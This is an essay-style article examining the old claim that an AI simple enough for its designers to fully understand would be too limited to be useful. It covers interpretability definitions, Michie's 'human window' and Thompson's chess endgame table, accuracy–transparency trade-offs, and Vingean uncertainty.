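# Analysable AI and useful AI: does understanding a system limit what it can do?

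## The claim and the background it needs

The analysability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which its designers can understand how it works. An old claim holds that an AI simple enough for its designers to understand completely would be too limited to be useful. The claim is directly relevant to today's most capable systems, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An automatic training process produces these systems, and the companies that make them can explain only part of how they work.

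The claim has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is a claim of principle, that no method could produce a system that is both intelligent and fully understood. The second is a claim about practice, that transparency reduces capability in the systems people actually build, so anyone who wants workings that people can follow must accept lower accuracy, weaker play or worse predictions.

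A single system that was both intelligent and fully understood would refute the claim of principle. It would not refute the claim of practice, which concerns how much performance is usually lost by making a system transparent. That loss may be large for photographs and zero for loan applications, and it may change from one decade to the next. The claim of principle also does not imply that transparency reduces performance today. Full understanding and intelligence might exclude each other only at a level that no present system reaches, and below that level readable systems might perform as well as any. Conversely, readable systems may perform worse at present only because researchers have neglected them. Much of the field's effort goes into whatever capabilities researchers can get, "interpretable or no", as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith noted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*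 (2022).

### Why a network can be readable and still opaque

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In a hand-written program, a person chose every instruction. For example, a programmer at a bank might write a program that refuses a mortgage if the yearly repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income or if the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, and otherwise accepts. Anyone who can read these rules can work out what the program will do with a given applicant, and why. Hand-written programs can grow too large for anyone to keep the whole in mind, even though a person thought of each line.

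For a trained model, the programmer instead writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for adjusting them. The procedure runs the formula on past cases, compares the results with the known outcomes, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the programmer stops the procedure and fixes the parameters. The bank now has a formula that fits its past cases and, if all went well, will fit new ones. No person chose the parameters, but that alone does not make the model opaque. A formula with three parameters, one each for income, debt and savings, is about as easy to follow as the hand-written rules.

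A neural network is a trained model that consists of many small units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron turns many numbers into one and passes the result on to neurons in the next layer, as the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein explained in the magazine Nautilus in 2016. In the usual design, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w₁ to wₙ set how heavily each input counts, b is a fixed offset, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. The arithmetic is simple, but f makes the network hard to analyse because the effect of one input comes to depend on the values of the others, at every layer. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and a person could read off how much each input counts.

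The number of weights also grows quickly. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) imagines a network that assesses mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. If fifty neurons read those facts and one more combines their outputs, the network has 100 × 50 + 50 = 5,050 weights. AlexNet, a photo-sorting network that was well known when Bornstein wrote, has over 60 million. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Bornstein that to understand it, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

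Nearly all current language models are neural networks trained on text. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next piece, which is a word or part of a word. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how bad these predictions are. The model can produce whole paragraphs by repeatedly adding the predicted piece to the text and predicting the next one. After this initial training, developers train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nothing in ordinary training favours an arrangement of them that a person could understand.

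The developers can print out every one of these numbers. They can also record the output of every neuron at every step, which no neuroscientist can do for a living brain. But they cannot explain what the numbers do together. A weight of 0.37 between two neurons means nothing on its own, since its effect depends on thousands of other weights, and a single behaviour usually depends on a great many weights. The particular numbers are also partly accidental. Yampolskiy quotes a passage on how training can produce several equally accurate models of the same data with different internal pathways, so an explanation of one need not fit the next. He grants that one could in principle rewrite any network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, but the result would be "human-readable not human-understandable". Such a network is opaque, meaning that its designers cannot explain how it works even though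 they can read every number in it.

Researchers dispute how opaque neural networks are. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) claims "total incomprehensibility" and attributes it to the surplus of parameters that makes networks learn well. "Total" is too strong, since Yosinski could already point in 2016 to a neuron in an image network that seemed to respond to faces, although Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubted that anyone could be certain of such readings. The 2025 paper is more convincing when it contrasts neural networks with nearly everything else engineers make. An engineer assembles a machine from parts whose functions she knows, and those parts from smaller parts, whereas training produces a working network without a list of its parts.

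### From Turing's pupil to the "common view"

People noticed early that the makers of a machine that learns may not fully understand it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked what it would take to build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote that he would be surprised if it needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it.

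With the quicker method, Turing wrote, the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs from the complete discipline of computation, but only slightly.

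This is much weaker than the claim. Turing argued that sixty patient programmers would take too long, not that they would fail or that their program would be worthless if they succeeded. Not understanding the machine's workings was a side effect of the faster method. If anything, he anticipated the claim of practice. He also separated understanding a machine from predicting it, with an example in each direction. The teacher he describes can partly predict a machine without understanding it. Turing had also put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He knew how it worked, but he defied anyone who had only its replies to learn enough from them to predict the next one.

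Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, came close to rejecting the claim of principle. He wrote that people may well be able to comprehend, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they can make. He worried that this understanding would come too late to prevent damage, so he wanted it to keep pace with performance. After ten to twenty hours of training and play, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them, and the designers of such machines no longer had an "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions. Wiener also wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", which is about obedience, though it resembles the claim. He was thinking of the clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs,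 and a master can lose control of a slave even if he understands the slave's motives perfectly well.

Wiener illustrated the danger with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who can start the enchanted broom but cannot stop it. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, used the same fable in 1977 when she asked how people might write programs that tend to keep control in human hands. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reprints in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, she answered that "programs should be intelligible and explicit", with nothing important hidden in procedures whose purpose is obscure. Programmers could meet that demand in hand-written programs by writing more plainly, but it is much harder to see how to meet it when nobody writes the most important part of the program.

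That had become the central difficulty by 2013, when Muehlhauser wrote about it. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI. He set out a view that he called common but declined to call a consensus. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and inspecting it from within allows further checks, but many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent. Systems built on explicit logical statements tend to be easier to examine than statistical ones, but are used less. Muehlhauser allowed for exceptions and mentioned efforts to make statistical methods more transparent.

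Muehlhauser's support for the trade-off came mainly from Nusser's 2009 work on machine learning in safety-related applications. Nusser described neural networks and similar methods as predicting well but usually being hard to interpret, and rule systems, decision trees and linear models as easy to interpret but usually less accurate. Muehlhauser added a graph by other researchers plotting a handful of methods by robustness and transparency, and he held that its downward trend was general. The statistician Leo Breiman had already described a similar trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In 2016 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, showed a conference a chart with deep networks at the least understandable end and decision trees at the other. This evidence reflects the considered experience of practitioners and deserves some weight,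 but it does not establish how much accuracy a readable model loses on a given task.

Muehlhauser himself doubted that the ranking of methods was as firm as it looked. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but that advantage may not hold at 100,000 of each. A system may seem transparent partly because of the software people use to inspect it. He also observed that a working computer copy of a human brain, if anyone could build one today, would be mostly a black box even though every bit of it was stored in a searchable database. On this view, whether a system uses logic or a network is a weaker guide to its transparency than the common view suggests, and its size may matter more.

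Yampolskiy openly makes the claim of principle. His example is a network that decides mortgage applications. An explanation of a refusal can cite the one or two most important facts about the applicant, but this is inaccurate because it leaves out the other 98 or more that also contributed. Or it can report all the facts and all the weights, which is accurate but amounts to handing over a copy of the network. Yampolskiy considers limiting an AI to decisions it can explain, but rejects this because the AI would not be making the best decisions. This is very nearly the old claim, but its conclusion is weaker, since a system that misses some of the best decisions is worse than it could be but may still be worth having. Yampolskiy also restricts the argument to "certain decisions" of very advanced systems and accepts that a program for tic-tac-toe is fully explainable.

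Others have reached similar conclusions by other routes. The historian George Dyson's "third law" of AI is much the same, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the narrower argument that any system expressive enough to count as a general intelligence is too expressive for an algorithm to prove safe. It is unclear who first stated outright that a fully analysable AI would be of little use. Turing and Wiener did not, and Boden probably did not believe it, since she demanded that programs be intelligible.

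### What depends on the answer

If the claim of principle is true, anyone who insists on full understanding must give up the benefits of powerful AI, and no research will change that. The alternative is to rely on something less than full understanding, such as tests, restrictions on what a system may do, or analysis of only some parts. If only the claim of practice is true, transparency still reduces what systems can do, but people can measure that loss and try to reduce it. Muehlhauser recommended the policy that follows from this, investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent.

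Users also differ in how much accuracy they will give up for a system they can understand. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, told Nautilus that he once offered an insurance company two models, an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules that he could explain in simple terms. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business. Nusser reported a similar attitude among experts in safety-related fields, who distrust neural networks even when the measured accuracy is very high, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every possible input. In such cases the more capable system is not the more useful one. The claim of practice is about capability, so it does not settle which system people should want.

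The stakes are higher for the most powerful systems. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that making a system safe and reliable requires understanding it well enough to predict its behaviour, and that in machine learning the ability to build a system often far exceeds the ability to understand how it works. Combined with the claim of principle, these points do not, as they stand, show that powerful AI cannot be made safe, because understanding a system well enough to predict its behaviour is a lower standard than understanding it completely. Turing's teacher can predict a little of the pupil's behaviour while knowing almost nothing of what happens inside the pupil.

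## What "fully analysable" and "useful" can mean

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict it, knowing how it works, or something else. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) found a similar ambiguity in machine learning. Researchers called their models "interpretable" as if the word had a settled meaning, but they meant different things by it and wanted it for different reasons. Lipton asked anyone making such a claim to define the term first. The old claim about analysable AI also needs a definition, because whether it is true may depend on the one chosen.

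### Six senses of "analysable"

A system is

- inspectable if its designers can read its code and all its stored numbers;
- simulatable if a person can work through it by hand, from input to output, in a reasonable time;
- decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning that a person can state;
- predictable if people can say what it will do without running it or a copy of it;
- mechanically explained if someone has given an account of how it produces its behaviour that is shorter than the system itself, uses concepts people can reason with, and is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that really takes place;
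- provable if someone can prove mathematically that it has a stated property, such as never exceeding a speed limit.

The terms "simulatable" and "decomposable" come from Lipton. He noticed that simulatability can mean two things for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It can mean that a person can hold the whole tree in mind, or only that they can follow a single case through it. A tree with a million endpoints is too large to hold in mind, but reaching any one of them may take only about twenty questions.

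Lipton illustrated decomposability with a tree in which one branch stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs must mean something too, so even a short formula fails the test if its two inputs are anonymous. He also warned against trusting these meanings too readily. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone who reads that weight as the vaccine's effect could get the direction wrong.

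Lipton also describes "algorithmic transparency", which concerns what can be proved about the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. They had no such guarantee for deep networks when he wrote. Others have since used the phrase to mean something close to being inspectable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it for a model whose path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model that classifies each new case by finding the most similar old one.

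Lipton distinguishes this from post-hoc explanation, which extracts information from a model after training, for instance as a written justification. Such explanations can be useful without being faithful. He describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' comments, explains the strategy. Its explanations may sound right without describing how the first model chose.

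Some researchers think that some of these senses include others. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The words can be defined that way, but on Lipton's definitions the formula with two anonymous inputs is a counterexample, because anyone can calculate its output even though nobody can say what its parts mean. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability and decomposability separately. For simulatability, people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and for decomposability they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range.

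Each sense also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited ability to compute. Each concept in the model must mean what it means to the user, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them only in ways the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement, even if every condition is clear. The old claim is about a system's designers, who may understand far more than the people who use it.

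### Five systems compared

Take an invented rule by which a bank computes

score = 3 × income + 2 × savings + years in job − 2 × debt − 4 × missed payments

and lends to anyone who scores 10 or more, with income, savings and debt in bands from 0 to 5. The bank's staff can read this rule, work it out on paper and say what each part is for. They can also prove things about it. Because the weight on income is positive, a rise in income can never turn an acceptance into a refusal.

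A rulebook of 100,000 rules is harder to analyse. Each rule may be plain, and a clerk with a good index could find the few that bear on one applicant. But someone who adds a rule cannot easily foresee its effects, since it may clash with any of the others. Mathematical proof can help. Muehlhauser's article for MIRI lists flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers among the software that engineers have verified this way, in part or in whole. They rarely verify everything. In the CICS project, a well-known use of such methods, they covered only about a tenth of the system. A proof also protects only against hazards that somebody thought to write into the specification.

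The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life has far fewer rules. It runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The whole mechanism is visible, and a child can work out a step by hand. Yet people usually have to run a large pattern to find out what it will do, and no method can determine for every pattern whether it will eventually die out (Rice's theorem sets a similar limit for computer programs). Similarly, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that a detailed simulation of the universe can rest entirely on Newtonian gravity while the shapes of the galaxies it produces remain hard to explain.

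Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made a table that lists the best move for every position in one chess endgame. Anyone can look up a move in it, and the way Thompson built it guarantees that the move is right, but it contains no reasons for the moves.

People can read every number in a large neural network, but they can do very little of its calculation by hand. Someone who did one multiplication a second without a break would need almost two years to use each of AlexNet's 60 million weights once. People can use tests to predict how often the network will be right on similar pictures, but they often can't predict which pictures it will get wrong.

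| | Inspectable | Simulatable | Decomposable | Predictable | Mechanically explained | Provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-variable score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 100,000 rules | yes | one case at a time | yes | poorly, where rules interact | in outline | some properties |
| Game of Life | yes | a few steps | yes | some patterns | the rules, but not every large pattern | some patterns, no general method |
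| Thompson's table | yes | yes, by look-up | each entry, but not its purpose | hardly, without looking moves up | no | yes, best play |
| Large neural network | yes | no | mostly not | on average | in part | narrow properties at most |

If "fully analysable" meant only "inspectable", all five systems would qualify, including the most capable networks, and the old claim would be false. If it meant passing every test, only the five-variable score would qualify. Most of the argument must therefore be about the senses in between.

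### Thompson's table and the human window

Donald Michie, who studied machine intelligence in Edinburgh, saw Thompson's table as a warning. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes the table, which covers the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson's computer worked backwards through every position, about four million by the book's count, and stored a best move for each. (The software company ChessBase gives 1.9 million, possibly because it counts positions differently, and dates the work to the early 1980s.) With correct play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions and needs at most 31 moves to mate or capture the rook. Masters could ordinarily rely on winning with the queen against any human opponent.

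At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against the table. Berliner had been world correspondence champion and Day was champion of Canada. Every position they faced was a winning one, but they tried many times and could not win. Chess players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this endgame, yet the table's moves separated them again and again. The two masters wanted to know the strategy behind this, but Thompson could not tell them, because the only answer to any such question was "It's in the table".

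Human players later did better. *Browne v Belle*, a post by DavidMMIX on a chess website, gives two games that the grandmaster Walter Browne played against the same kind of table. Browne gave up the first as a draw after 45 moves because he could not win within the fifty that the rules allowed. He won the second in 1978. In its last 16 moves he repeatedly left the defender in a position where any move made things worse, a tactic that DavidMMIX recommends remembering. So the endgame contains ideas that a person can learn and use, although Thompson's table does not list them.

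Michie and Johnston placed the possible programs for a skill on a scale. Programs at one end, such as Thompson's table, store every answer and calculate almost nothing, so they give a person too little reasoning to follow. Programs at the other end store little and search through huge numbers of possible continuations. They can print all their reasoning, but the printout might run to a hundred million positions. Between the two is a narrow band, which Michie and Johnston called the "human window", where both the memory and the calculation are on a human scale. They estimated that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about eighteen elementary discriminations a second.

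*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, a later analysis by van Emden and Vellino, places a program in the human window if people can both understand it and carry it out. A person can understand the rules of chess and check that a search program follows them, but cannot carry out the search. One could print the table like a telephone directory and look up the right move without knowing why it is right.

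Van Emden and Vellino describe two programs for Thompson's endgame that come closer to this. The first groups positions that call for the same move and describes each group with a rule. The second divides the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only as far as the next goal. Van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's view that there is a spectrum of "equally complete and correct" programs, which differ in how much they store and how much they calculate. If he was right, the table is opaque because of how Thompson stored the skill, and playing the endgame perfectly does not require an opaque program.

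This affects how to read Michie's best-known demand. He and Johnston wrote that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency", and that people could afford this because machines keep getting cheaper and human beings do not. The performance they had in mind was mainly the efficient use of memory and processing time, and a program can waste both and still play perfect chess, so their demand is less of a concession to the claim of practice than it seems. They also accepted that a program that schedules jobs well could be a complete black box. They insisted on the human window only for work that was very complex or carried grave responsibility, such as air traffic control, air defence and nuclear power.

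Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the programs in the middle would need the fewest resources, because both extremes have diminishing returns. They support this with general reasoning and a sketched curve, not measurements. For the whole game of chess, a grandmaster-strength program that worked within the human window was still hypothetical. Michie's case is good evidence that some opacity is avoidable, but it comes from a four-piece endgame.

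### Size and inspection tools

Some arithmetic supports Muehlhauser's doubt that a logical system stays easy to follow as it grows. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that could interact, and a set of 100,000 rules has about five billion. Checking every pair in the larger set, which is 500 times longer, would therefore take about 250,000 times as much work. Lipton similarly argued that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that learned models differ from the classical models of physics only in size.

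Size affects some kinds of understanding more than others. A growing system quickly becomes impossible to work through by hand, but its size doesn't change what each rule means, and proof is still possible if the system is regular enough. The same procedure generated all four million moves, so Thompson did not have to check them one at a time. Small systems can also be hard to understand. Muehlhauser noted that a probabilistic network with a few hundred nodes may be no clearer than a large neural network if the nodes don't correspond to human concepts.

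Inspection tools matter too, as Muehlhauser suspected. A user can query a probabilistic network for the probability of an event, but cannot necessarily query a large set of logical rules this way. A good search tool might make up some of the difference. A bad display can also hide what a readable system is doing. Muehlhauser cites Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because the interface of a ship's missile system was unclear.

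Michie and Johnston thought that tools could help only to a limited extent. They compared adding a friendly interface to an unsuitable program with handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curvature of the earth. In their view, designers have to change how the program itself represents the problem. They are right about software that merely displays Thompson's entries more neatly, but less convincing about tools that look for patterns. Van Emden and Vellino point out that machine learning can find the features shared by all positions with the same best move, and so turn the table into a much smaller set of rules. Whether those rules count as a tool for reading the table or as a new program, people can learn things from them that they could not learn from the table alone.

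### Capability and usefulness

Capability is how well a system performs a task, as measured by accuracy, loss, playing strength or a benchmark score. Usefulness is what the system is worth to the people who deploy it, which also depends on its cost, whether they trust it and how easily they can find and fix its faults.

In 1975, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens installed a highly automated rolling mill at IJmuiden. The managers expected output to rise, but it fell. According to Michie and Johnston, consultants from British Steel blamed the interface between the machine and its operators, who did not fully understand the control programs and could not see the steel. Van Emden and Vellino add that the operators were tempted to intervene when the system was working as accurately as intended, and that once they had learned to leave it alone, they intervened too late when something really went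 wrong. The controller was capable, but the mill as a whole produced less than plants with traditional controls. The designers may have understood their programs quite well, but the operators did not.

Michie and Johnston also mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives but could not explain its conclusions. Doctors used it only because their superiors pressed them to. Both stories come from writers campaigning for transparent machines, and neither shows how often such failures happen.

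Readability can also make a system less useful. Lipton reports that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, chose a simple type of model partly because people could interpret it. One input is a person's debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. This raises their score without making them any more likely to repay. Lipton also warns against sacrificing predictive power merely to win doctors' trust, if a more accurate model would do more for patients.

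### What counts as a trade-off

People often infer a trade-off from comparisons of existing systems, such as Muehlhauser's graph of robustness against transparency. This kind of graph shows a correlation, but whether there is a trade-off depends on the best that anyone could achieve at each level of analysability.

To state this exactly, fix a task, a way of measuring one sense of analysability, and a budget of data, computing power and labour. Let a(s) be how analysable a system s is and c(s) how capable it is. Then define

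F(a) = the highest c(s) among all possible systems with a(s) ≥ a

F can never rise as a increases, because a stricter demand for analysability only removes candidates. If F falls between two levels of analysability, there is a trade-off, and the size of the fall is the capability lost. The trade-off frontier is the set of systems that nobody can make more analysable without losing capability, or more capable without losing analysability. Van Emden and Vellino draw a frontier of this kind, but they plot memory against processing, so their frontier does not show how much capability a system loses by being more readable.

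The claim of principle is that F, at full analysability, is too low for the system to be worth having. The claim of practice is that F slopes downwards in the range where people build systems. Barbiero and colleagues reject the claim of practice, calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They report interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. Their result applies to interpretability as they define it, and someone who wanted to predict a model's every answer might still have to accept a less useful model.

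A correlation between opacity and accuracy can mislead someone who is choosing a single model. Suppose a bank tests eight models on the same past loans. The four opaque models are right in 91, 90, 89 and 88 per cent of cases, an average of 89.5. The four readable models are right in 91, 84, 82 and 79 per cent, an average of 84. The opaque models are better on average, but the bank needs only one model, and the best readable one is as accurate as the best opaque one. The bank can therefore insist on readability without losing accuracy.

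The averages can mislead in the other direction too. If the readable models stay the same but the opaque ones score 95, 80, 78 and 75, an average of 82, the readable models are better on average. But the best model is opaque, so a bank that insists on readability loses four points of accuracy.

The best existing models show which scores are possible, but not where the frontier lies. A hundred readable models that score 80 would not rule out one that scores 91, since perhaps nobody has tried hard enough to build it. A tie between the best readable model and the best opaque model is also provisional, because someone may improve the opaque one.

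### Fixed and growing costs

A developer may be able to make a system analysable without losing accuracy by using more computing power or human labour. A report that analysable models score two points lower therefore means little unless it also includes the limits on computing power and labour for each kind of model.

How the extra cost of readability changes as systems grow also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an opaque system costs $1 million to train and an equally good readable one costs $3 million. At a hundred times the size, the opaque system costs $100 million. If the extra $2 million is a fixed cost, the readable system costs $102 million, and few developers would object. If readability always triples the cost, it costs $300 million. If the multiple grows from three to thirty, it costs $3 billion, and only someone with a very strong reason would pay. The three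 cases look the same at the smallest size, so researchers have to measure at several sizes, as some have done for weight-sparse language models, in which most of the weights are zero.

In chess, the table needed for perfect play by look-up grows rapidly with the number of pieces. A complete table for king and pawn against king has 98,304 entries, and Thompson's has about four million, so look-up is practical with four pieces on the board. It is impossible for the whole game, with thirty-two pieces, because there are far more legal positions than any computer could store (van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰).

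The labour required can grow in the same way. An analyst who checked fifty rules a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to check 100,000 rules. Checking a billion parameters at the same pace would take 20 million working days. Simple models can also require a lot of human work before training begins. Lipton observed that linear models often match deep networks only after experts have heavily processed the inputs by hand, and the processed inputs may then be harder to interpret than the raw ones. If Michie and Johnston were right about prices, labour is the more worrying cost in the long run, unless machines can do much of the analysis.

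## Whether a system is worth having if its designers can foresee what it will do

One argument for the old claim starts from the premise that a system is useful only if it gives people something they could not get without it. Designers who fully understand a system can work out its outputs themselves, so it gives them nothing and is not worth having. The argument does not depend on how the system is built, so if it is sound, it supports the claim of principle.

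*Justifiable AI*, a 2018 Ribbonfarm blog essay on whether AI systems can explain their decisions, makes a similar argument. If an explanation described everything an AI does in a way that a person could follow, it would be a simpler version of the AI's own algorithm, and nobody would have needed the network and its training data. The essay adds in a note that if you can reduce an AI to pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, you don't need that AI.

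### Two meanings of "can"

The designers of a pocket calculator understand it completely. They can multiply 4,739 by 8,216 with pencil and paper and get 38,935,624, the same number the calculator displays. People buy calculators anyway, because a calculator is much faster and does not make carrying errors.

The argument from prediction fails here because its two premises are plausible only on different readings of "can". If a useful system must supply what people could not get without it, even with unlimited time and patience, then calculators are useless, which is absurd. It is sensible to require only that the system supply what people could not otherwise get as quickly, cheaply or reliably. But the argument then holds only if designers can work out the outputs that quickly, cheaply and reliably themselves, and a calculator's designers cannot.

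The argument also treats a system's designers as its only users. The people who write a tax program may be able to calculate anyone's tax bill, but most of their customers can't. Many systems are also useful for what they do, whether or not they tell anyone anything new. An engineer who knows exactly when a thermostat will turn on the heating still wants the thermostat, since otherwise she would have to turn on the heating herself. A railway signal is useful mainly because people can foresee what it will do.

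Turing dealt with a similar argument in his 1950 paper. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing considered a version of this objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry and took risks. For instance, he might assume that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same, forget that he had only assumed it, and be surprised by the result.

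Turing had a better argument than these surprises, which could be explained by his not fully understanding his machines. The argument also applies to people who make no mistakes. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that when a mind learns a fact, all the fact's consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". This assumption is false, and it leads people to conclude that working out consequences has no value. A student can know every axiom of Euclid's geometry without knowing Pythagoras's theorem, and a machine that derived the theorem would tell her something new even if she had written its program.

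Turing expected critics to object that any surprise comes from a creative act in the mind of the person surprised, so the machine deserves no credit for it. He answered that a surprise from a book or another person depends on the same creative act. Who gets the credit doesn't affect whether the system is worth having, since the student has learned the theorem either way.

### Finding an answer and checking it

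Some problems make the value of working things out especially clear, because it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn. Dividing by 2, 3 and 5 fails, 7 leaves a remainder of 2, 11 leaves 9 and 13 leaves 1. In all, 23 primes fail before the next one, 89, divides exactly and gives 97. Someone who is simply told the answer needs one multiplication to check it:

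89 × 97 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633

The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. If the two factors are primes of ten digits each, the same method may have to go through as many as 455 million primes, while a person could still check the answer on paper. There are better methods. Someone might notice that 8,633 equals 93² − 4², which is (93 − 4) × (93 + 4), and get the answer almost at once, but this trick is quick only when the two factors are close together. No published method lets an ordinary computer factor very large numbers about as easily as it multiplies them, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

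A program that factors a number by trying each prime in turn takes only a few lines. The programmer can understand every line and prove that the program always finds the factors, without knowing the factors of a given large number until she runs it. This is a counterexample to the argument from prediction.

People who do not understand a program also benefit when its answers are easier to check than to find. They can use a factoring program without knowing how it works if they can check each answer, and machine-checked proofs make this possible for much harder problems. But many answers are hard or impossible to check. Confirming that a chess move is best may take most of the work of finding it. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

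The Ribbonfarm argument has a different weakness. If a readable explanation reproduces everything an AI does, someone could run it as a program that would be as capable as the original and that people could follow. The opaque network would then be unnecessary, but the old claim would also be refuted, since the readable program would be worth having. People might still need the network to discover that program, much as van Emden and Vellino suggested using machine learning to extract rules from Thompson's table of chess moves.

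A method can be quick to describe and still take a long time to carry out. A person can learn in a minute how to find factors by trial division, but doing it 455 million times would take the rest of their life. Reducing an AI to pseudocode shows that people understand its method, but they may still need a computer to run it.

### Foreseeing the result without foreseeing the moves

The argument from prediction is stronger when a system is better at something than its designers are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of MIRI, discusses such cases under the name "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

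*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to create, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, they could have played those moves themselves and been as good as Deep Blue. They weren't, so they could not predict all its moves. They could predict the result better, because they knew that it would try to win and could be fairly confident that it would beat almost anyone.

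The Arbital article uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, to show how you can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves that decide it. Suppose that at each turn you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's legal moves is. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play like a beginner.

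The difference also appears when a move surprises you. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because its search has probably found something you missed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so you should expect to do better. You therefore know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win, which your forecasts of single moves leave out.

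Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for expecting it to win, even when they could not predict its moves, because they had written the procedure by which it compared positions and chose between them. This kind of understanding would help much less with a machine whose aims nobody knew, although Arbital suggests that people might still recognise competent engineering in a machine of unknown purpose, such as an alien device with superconducting cables. Confidence about the result also depends on the starting position. If Deep Blue had to begin without its queen, a strong opponent might reasonably expect to win.

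### What survives of the argument

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises the point about Deep Blue to domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. In chess, if a weaker player could name the stronger player's move in every position, unaided and within the time allowed at the board, he could make those moves himself and play just as well, so he would not be weaker.

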